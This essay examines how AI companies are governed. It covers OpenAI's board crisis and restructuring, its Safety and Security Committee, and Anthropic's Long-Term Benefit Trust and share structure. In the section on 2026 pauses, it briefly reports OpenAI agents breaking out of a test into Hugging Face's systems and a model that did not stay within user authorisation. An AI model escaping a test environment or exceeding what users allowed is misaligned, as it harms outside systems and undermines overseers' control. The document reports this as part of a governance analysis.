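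Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward managers for higher profits but can't easily reward guardians for benefiting society, because nobody agrees on how to measure that. They add that if investors also can't dismiss the guardians, nothing stops the guardians from taking a dramatic stand that costs investors a great deal and sets back the mission. They call this combination "double trouble" and find it at Ben & Jerry's, where the licensee ended up with permanent rights, and at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back.

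The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in July 2021, but they acknowledge it also published disappointing results around then. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever shares, less than a thousandth of the company's value. The chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022, but he had also made a failed bid for another company's consumer health business. The lawsuits and bad publicity were certainly costly, but probably much less costly than the fall in the share price suggests.

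Without the boycott, Zinger would probably have kept selling ice cream in the same places under a renewed licence. The board therefore didn't cause those sales, but it harmed the mission by losing the chance to end them later. It did gain the almond contract, which it would have been unlikely to get without a fight. Even so, the board failed at its main aim, and the members who pursued that aim are no longer on it.

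Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check the paper's account of the costs against other sources.

The small number of cases is a more serious problem. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start, and only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, gave investors no way to remove the guardians. Both had a crisis, but two cases are too few to show how likely a crisis is. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Ben & Jerry's also had two decades without an open conflict. Those years may have included more successes like the Waterbury factory, or many occasions when the board quietly gave in.

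Another explanation is that the board lacked allies in 2021. In 2008, workers and their town had their own reasons to resist a factory closure. In 2021, the people with power over Unilever mostly opposed the board, including state governments and Nelson Peltz, an investor who urged the company to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. The founders publicly supported the subsidiary's directors but no longer owned the company. The directors had the same formal powers in both disputes. In terms of the compliance condition, obeying them had become much more expensive for Unilever, while overriding them led mainly to a lawsuit that Unilever could afford to settle.

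The two explanations are partly compatible. A director whom nobody can dismiss has less reason to check who would support her before starting a fight. Fried and Reiter suggest the directors may have overestimated their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. But the explanations imply different remedies. Fried and Reiter favour giving a large majority of investors the right to remove the guardians, as Anthropic does, though they admit this makes guardians less able to protect the public. If the problem was a lack of allies, this right would make it worse, because the guardians would be easier to remove and still have nobody to defend them.

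### What better design could have changed

A company that designs an ethics board has to decide what the board is for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and where its money and information come from. Different choices might have prevented some failures. An appointments committee that consulted people before naming the first members might have warned Google about its employees' objections. Axon's board needed a right to delay a product launch, because a right to be consulted did little to constrain a chief executive who had decided to ignore the board.

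An outside board's rights are also usually easier to enforce if they are in the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares. If the board has only a contract, a company that breaks it may just have to pay compensation. But Ben & Jerry's board had rights in both its contract and the company's governing documents, and it still lost. Unilever gave the disputed business to someone else, and Magnum changed the bylaws. A court may yet find some of this unlawful, but the old directors have been out of office since the start of the year. A well-drafted charter would have to anticipate such moves, for example by requiring the board's consent to any change in its members' terms.

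Some proposals borrow from independent government agencies. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recommends protecting the safety teams inside AI companies from dismissal. The company's board would have to approve appointments to these teams, which would have a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth. The teams would also report directly to the board, so the chief executive couldn't control what the board learned. Direct reporting could have helped Meta's Oversight Board, which had to rely on Meta's description of its cross-check program.

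Caputo used the Federal Trade Commission as one of his models, but noted that the law was moving against its members' protection from dismissal, which the Supreme Court has since struck down. The ruling doesn't apply to companies, which can still protect their safety staff. But removing the commissioners' protection took a Supreme Court decision, while a company can often change its internal rules quickly. Caputo thinks companies would still need outside regulation.

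Yoshino and Lemos, drawing on their experience at Meta's board, propose fixed terms, removal only for cause, published reasons and funding that the company can't take back. Meta's board already has an irrevocable trust, which protects the money Meta has paid in but doesn't oblige Meta to pay in more. An initial payment large enough to fund the board from investment income would solve this. At a return of 4% a year, an annual budget of $30 million would require an initial payment of $750 million. Meta could easily afford that, but few smaller companies could, and an overseer with permanent funding might still lose its access and its cases.

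Yoshino and Lemos also want companies to respond publicly to every recommendation. This does little to constrain a company when nobody acts on a bad answer, as Hun Sen's case suggests. It would do more if employees, customers or lenders had agreed beforehand what they would do when the company rejected its board's advice. Google's employees showed in 2019 that they could change the company's plans, but they did so to get rid of a council they didn't trust. A council whose members they had helped to choose might have been able to call on them for support.

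## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit board that governed OpenAI could dismiss the company's chief executive, a power that the boards set up by Google, Axon, Meta and Ben & Jerry's lacked. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

### Why investors had no vote

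OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it created a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI explained that year that investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024 but got no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to an article in Mint by a scholar of nonprofits.

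In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, explains that a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and that the board answered only to itself. Investors had accepted OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a holding company, which put the company's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned that it might never make one.

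The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who owned no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Once Sutskever sided with them, they had the four votes they needed for a majority and did not need any investor's approval.

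### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work. Its statement gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that day, and three more people were reportedly leaving, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

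On Saturday, investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of wrongdoing or the company's safety practices.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati and other executives supported his return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

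On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers claimed that Microsoft had promised every employee a job. About 700 of the 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The departing directors won two concessions from Altman, who accepted an investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back.

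### What the directors needed but did not control

The directors could choose a chief executive, but they could not make employees work for the person they chose. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Sam Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee who had planned to sell $2 million of shares could have lost more that weekend than she earned in several years.

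Her threat to resign would have been weak if she had nowhere to go, but Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees and match their pay. Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI's models ran on and had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. It could therefore hire Altman and almost everyone who worked for him, even though it had no vote on whether he kept his job at OpenAI.

The employees may have had motives besides money. Many admired Altman or distrusted a decision nobody had explained to them, and some probably signed because their colleagues had. But TIME also attributes Altman's return to a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity.

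The directors also depended on Altman for information. They said he had kept them from knowing what they needed to know, but they told the staff almost nothing, so employees had to decide whether to believe an accusation against a leader they knew without seeing evidence for it.

By Monday, keeping Altman out would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with about 70 employees. Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A board willing to accept that outcome is usually hard to threaten, but OpenAI's staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

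### The dispute over why they did it

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper criticising OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati.

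Altman has said that he believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with "more grace and care". Taylor and Summers rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims, writing that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for months and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. The lawyers found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that those directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Altman then rejoined the board.

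The summary is useful evidence, but it is not fully independent. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also published only the summary. It may conflict less with Toner's account than it appears to, because directors can lose trust in someone over what he tells them about safety without believing any particular product is dangerous.

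Former directors also testified that Altman had misled them, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because Musk's lawsuit was not about that.

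### Too little power, or power used badly?

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, criticize how the directors used their power. They argue that dismissing Altman nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and may have made the company less safe, since safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competitors. This effect is hard to establish because Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped build the case against Altman, then supported his return and left months later, perhaps for other reasons.

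The directors made mistakes. They had no successor who would stand by them, no public explanation and no agreement with Microsoft. Toner said they kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected anything. But they could have prepared a detailed statement in secret and published it on the Friday.

But better preparation might not have been enough. Even if the statement had persuaded half of the people who signed the letter, OpenAI would still have risked losing 350 of its 770 employees to Microsoft. According to TIME, Toner and McCauley concluded that companies' self-regulation would prove unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives". The number of employees who could still have left supports that explanation, although Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to prefer it to one that blames them.

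A more skilful board could probably have got better terms, such as a stronger investigation or seats for more of the old directors. But it is hard to see how it could have kept Altman out unless Microsoft or a large group of employees had agreed to that beforehand. The directors had the power to dismiss him, the strongest on the ladder, but nobody was ready to punish him for refusing to go. Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, had only a regulation to protect him, but Congress was ready to punish Nixon for dismissing him.

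### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

The old structure also made it harder to raise money. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, according to Mint. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that by then Altman was planning to end the nonprofit board's control.

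State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes how OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business, then changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from the two offices.

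This is the clearest constraint in OpenAI's history, because the company had publicly announced its plan before it gave way. It is harder to tell how much the attorneys general contributed, because the account comes from one of the offices claiming credit, and Musk, former employees and campaign groups were also fighting the plan. But the attorneys general had leverage, because they could have taken OpenAI to court when investors wanted the restructuring finished, and OpenAI had no say over their jobs.

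California stood to lose jobs and tax revenue if OpenAI left. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) discusses both at length, and its first commitment is that OpenAI's headquarters will stay in the state. A state that fears losing a large employer may negotiate less forcefully with it.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance profit with a stated public purpose.

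| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit board | Foundation board, which appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Duty to the mission | Ahead of profit | Ahead of profit on safety and security, balanced with other interests elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Who declares that OpenAI has reached AGI | Nonprofit board | OpenAI, subject to an outside panel's verification |

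The second row limits the mission's legal priority to questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, had warned that directors of the new company would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. OpenAI agreed that directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. But someone must first decide which questions belong in that category. A plan to make a chatbot hold teenagers' attention for longer could reach the board as a safety question or a commercial one.

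The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company's shares, but a special class of stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Mint article confuses ownership with control when it claims that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control. The Foundation's board can give up the special stock, but it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to lose its control over appointments.

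The Foundation's 26% stake creates a different problem. It was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $13 billion. The directors can't keep that money themselves, but they may not want their charity to lose it.

The agreement with California avoids one weakness of Gujarat's pollution audits. The attorney general can hire experts to review major changes and bill the Foundation, so OpenAI pays for its examiners without choosing them. The agreement is weaker on training, because the company's compliance officer helps provide the yearly course that directors who sit on both boards must take on their duty to the mission.

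### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that the committee included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and OpenAI gave it power over releases. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

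The agreements with the attorneys general made the committee's position more secure. It stays part of the Foundation, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter can't join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

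The power to delay a model is easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because a delay loses OpenAI some sales but gives few employees a reason to leave. England's Parliament similarly learned that demanding a minister's removal was safer than leaving the king's army unpaid, so it could demand removals more often.

The committee still depends on the board that created it. The Foundation's directors choose the committee's members and can change its authority, although they must notify the attorney general of any material change. By November 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the committee blocked an important product, those nine would be responsible for both the committee and the company.

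The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, so Weissman's doubt is reasonable.

### Bankers and a critic join the board

In July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. Quartz (2026) linked the appointments to a possible public share offering, and Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Vince would chair the audit committee. Their experience is useful to a company preparing to publish its accounts, but it is little evidence of how they would vote on a dangerous model.

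Of the 11 directors, only Altman and D'Angelo were already on the board when Altman became chief executive in 2019. The other nine, or 82%, are co-opted by the measure that Coles and colleagues used, compared with 47% on the average board they studied. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board himself. That seems too strong, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss him and Taylor joined under a deal with the old directors.

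Paul Christiano, who joined in September, is an even less obvious ally. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he then founded a nonprofit that studies the same problem. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He also wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

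A public resignation by someone with these views would embarrass OpenAI, and that possibility may give him more influence than his single vote on the committee. But while he stays, his presence may make people less suspicious of the company. He seems aware of this, since he asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's. The difference matters because OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Under Delaware's terms, any two such directors are enough, so Christiano seems to satisfy them. California's terms refer to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October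 2025. In early November 2026, after the one-year deadline, OpenAI's website still described the change as a future one.

### Who stopped the training and the release?

OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work several times in 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as reasons for slowing down. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on 28 August.

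OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. The committee can halt any release, so it must at least have chosen not to halt this one. Later that month OpenAI temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models after further security concerns, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version that had not reliably stayed within what users authorised.

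Managers explained these decisions in public. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, and CBS News' report on the delay, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, does not mention the committee. Staff also appear to decide when to pause day-to-day work. If monitoring flags a serious violation during training and employees can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the work.

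The committee has said much less publicly. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his views, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. The public record does not establish whether the committee ordered the pauses and the shelving, approved them or only heard about them.

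The committee may have told managers not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Or the managers may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse, which would still count as restraint. Or they may have wanted to drop it anyway, because another incident would have been embarrassing after a summer of bad publicity and before an expected share listing. In that case the committee did not constrain them, even if it held a formal vote.

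OpenAI also lost fairly little by stopping. It had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before it shelved this one, and more were on the way. Its new training safeguards were a bigger burden, adding about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, Fortune (2026) reported. But even that is small compared with what OpenAI would lose by giving up a flagship product while competitors sold theirs. Nobody yet knows whether the committee could make OpenAI do that.

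If investors dislike the Foundation's powers, the company may try to weaken them before any such test. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement so it could sell its shares at a good price.

Minutes showing what managers proposed before the committee gave its view would help establish who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI promised California it would report publicly on its mission at least once a year, but the agreement does not require those reports to list the committee's decisions.

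## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients of its rival Anthropic wanted to know whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, said it could. The answer depends largely on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose Anthropic's directors but can't dismiss its chief executive.

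### How the Trust works

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and the company added the Trust in 2023. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special share, Class T, which gives it votes but no profits, so the trustees would lose no money if a decision halved Anthropic's value.

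Morley, Berger and Simmerman, a Yale law professor and two corporate lawyers who helped to design the arrangement, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Their account is well informed but naturally sympathetic. They say that under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each choice, but don't have to follow the advice. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so a trustee who wants to stay has to keep the confidence of the others.

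The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees' right to information is broad, but they can only ask for a document if they have some idea that it exists.

The Trust's disclosed powers don't include a veto over model releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to dismiss the chief executive in the company's 2026 share prospectus. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could urge the directors they elected to stop it. But those directors have their own legal duty to balance profit against the company's mission and the interests of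 people affected, and they might disagree. The trustees could then replace them and hope the new directors voted differently, but the model might have been on sale for weeks by then.

The Trust's power is therefore better suited to long-running disagreements about the company's direction than to urgent ones about a single product. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release directly, although it depends on the board that appoints it.

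Anthropic does have to warn the Trust about some major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples based on the charter as it stood before the share sale: transferring a sufficiently capable model, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. A warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors, if those directors have enough votes.

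### Thirty-eight days with a majority

The Trust took almost three years to get those votes. In December 2023 it could elect one of the five directors. It appointed Jay Kreps, a technology executive, who must have joined around spring 2024 because he had served for about two years when he left in May 2026. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, came next. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

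Outsiders still couldn't tell which directors Anthropic was counting as Trust appointees. It had announced in February that Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, was joining the board, but hadn't said who chose him. By elimination, loops concluded that the Trust had chosen him. Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, thought Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei. If he is right, the Trust's majority included an executive it was supposed to help oversee.

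Kreps stepped down on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement. That left three directors whom the Trust had apparently chosen and three whom stockholders had elected: Yasmin Razavi, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so the stockholder-elected directors would have won most votes that split the board between the two groups.

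The seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months later. The trustees had the power to restore their majority but hadn't used it. They may have been looking carefully for someone without conflicts of interest, since loops presumes that Kreps left because of such conflicts.

Anthropic had already made an important change to its safety policy by then. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Trust had chosen no more than three of the six directors at that point, so the change can't show what a board with a Trust majority would have done.

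It also doesn't show what the trustees wanted. They may have agreed that if Anthropic paused alone, it would only help less careful companies. They may have objected and lost. Or they may have persuaded Anthropic to soften an earlier draft, which would count as a constraint. Only a dated record of the drafts and the trustees' advice could show which of these happened.

Anthropic's position was similar in the autumn. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

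### Trustees from outside AI safety

One of the early trustees was Paul Christiano, the specialist in AI safety who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. By October of that year he and the other early safety specialist on the Trust had long gone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people who had replaced or outlasted them:

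| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs a national security think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security |

The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining the Trust, but he was no longer on it by October.

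Zach Stein-Perlman, who started the online discussion Kingston joined, called the possible loss of the two safety experts "maybe quite concerning". Kingston thinks the trustees he knew of, who did not yet include Stubbs, could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well. He is less confident that they could represent concerns about people losing control of AI systems. But he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning about that danger, so a trustee doesn't have to be a specialist to take it seriously.

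The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large organisations may be good at that. Bernanke also led an institution meant to resist government pressure. But a group without technical knowledge is less able to decide what to ask the company. A trustee who has never evaluated an AI model may not think to ask how the company chose its tests or which results it left out of a summary. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who is rarely well informed leaves most decisions to the people being overseen. Mowshowitz similarly says the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

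The trustees could make up for this by choosing directors with technical knowledge. But the directors who have joined since 2024 and whom Anthropic or outside observers say the Trust chose are mainly business executives and a former government official. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, form the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but he would still need specialists to explain how an AI model might hide a fault from its testers.

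### How the share sale changed the balance

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering to date.

The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
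|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Only where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing its directors | No |

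The single Class F share lets the founders outvote everyone else on most stockholder matters, including the choice of every director the Trust doesn't choose. Selling more shares to the public can't dilute its voting power. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that any four of the seven founders can direct its vote. If no four agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if the number of founders still at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days.

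The prospectus defends this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Spreading control among seven people makes it harder for one person to dominate the company, but the founders have a large financial stake, while the trustees have none. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder held more than 240 million shares at the end of September. Those shares would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

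His comment appears in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), which also describes a less visible change. The Trust can choose only three of the seven directors alone, though reports often say it elects four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of press coverage, explains that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth. The board's nominating committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal.

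The founders are expected to control this committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies where one stockholder chooses most of the directors. Anthropic qualified for this exemption because of the Trust's power over the board, and the exemption allowed Amodei to join the committee.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper on mission guardians, told The New York Times that the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority but didn't fundamentally change how Anthropic is governed. This seems right while the Trust and the founders agree, because they can settle on a seventh director whom both like. In a serious dispute, the changes could matter a great deal. If the Trust wanted the board to replace Dario Amodei, and its three directors voted for this while the founders'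 three voted against, the seventh director would decide the outcome. That director would have needed the committee's consent to join the board, and the Trust couldn't remove them without it.

If the Trust and the committee can't agree on a candidate, the seat may stay empty. The board would then be split three to three, and if the old tie-breaking rule survived the share sale, Dario Amodei could decide many of the tied votes. He couldn't break a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would presumably fail anyway.

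No investor or committee had approved the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. Israel's claim that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic is therefore stronger now than when he made it, because the founders have more control over the board. That control should reassure investors who feared a sudden dismissal, but it also makes it less likely that the Trust could force one.

### Who can end or overrule the Trust

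Descriptions of the Trust disagree about who can override it, partly because they concern different actions and some were written before Anthropic changed its charter and others after.

| Act | Who has to agree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the Trust without the trustees | A large majority of stockholders | Morley and colleagues, on the original design |
| Converting Class T into ordinary stock | The Trust and large majorities of several share classes | loops, on the charter before the share sale |
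| Appointing or removing the seventh director | The Trust and the nominating committee | Head Topics, on the prospectus |
| Overruling the Trust | The founders and employees together | Mowshowitz, on the prospectus |

According to Morley and colleagues, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a largely machine-made reference page, lists approval by 75% of certain voting shares as one of two routes to such a change before November 2025. If that is right, the threshold should be higher now.

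loops found no clause in the charter that would let stockholders override the Trust. This doesn't prove that they can't. The Trust also has its own governing agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published when loops was writing, and loops presumed that a way for stockholders to dissolve the Trust was in there. Fried and Reiter's account of a stockholder termination right fits this explanation.

Mowshowitz's reading is the most relevant to the company today because he worked from the full prospectus. It also helps explain the employees' special shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. If the Trust's future is one of those matters, the founders would need employees' support to override the trustees.

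It matters a great deal whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the large majority. If it does, public stockholders can't end the Trust alone, because all of them together have only 49.9% of the votes. The share of public votes that the founders would need to join them is:

(required majority − 50.1) / 49.9

To end the Trust, the founders would need about half of the public's votes if the required majority is 75%, and about 70% of them if it is 85%. If the founders' shares don't count, they would need to persuade many more of the other stockholders, but those stockholders might be able to end the Trust against the founders' wishes.

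The evidence suggests that some combination of stockholders can end or override the Trust without its consent, and that the founders' cooperation has become much more important since the share sale. The exact majority required is less certain. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the Trust's agreement in full and explaining plainly which shares count.

### Does a way to end the Trust make it powerless?

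Stein-Perlman suspected that the Trust might be powerless, because stockholders could take away its powers without the trustees' consent. The theory of credible limits supports his worry, since a trustee who expects investors to abolish the Trust after an unpopular decision has a reason to avoid such decisions, and outsiders would not know she had held back.

Morley and colleagues present the same rule as a safeguard for stockholders. Nobody had tried this kind of trust before, and they describe it as a modest experiment that might need correcting. They argue that the company can make the Trust harder to change as AI becomes more powerful and people learn how well the arrangement works.

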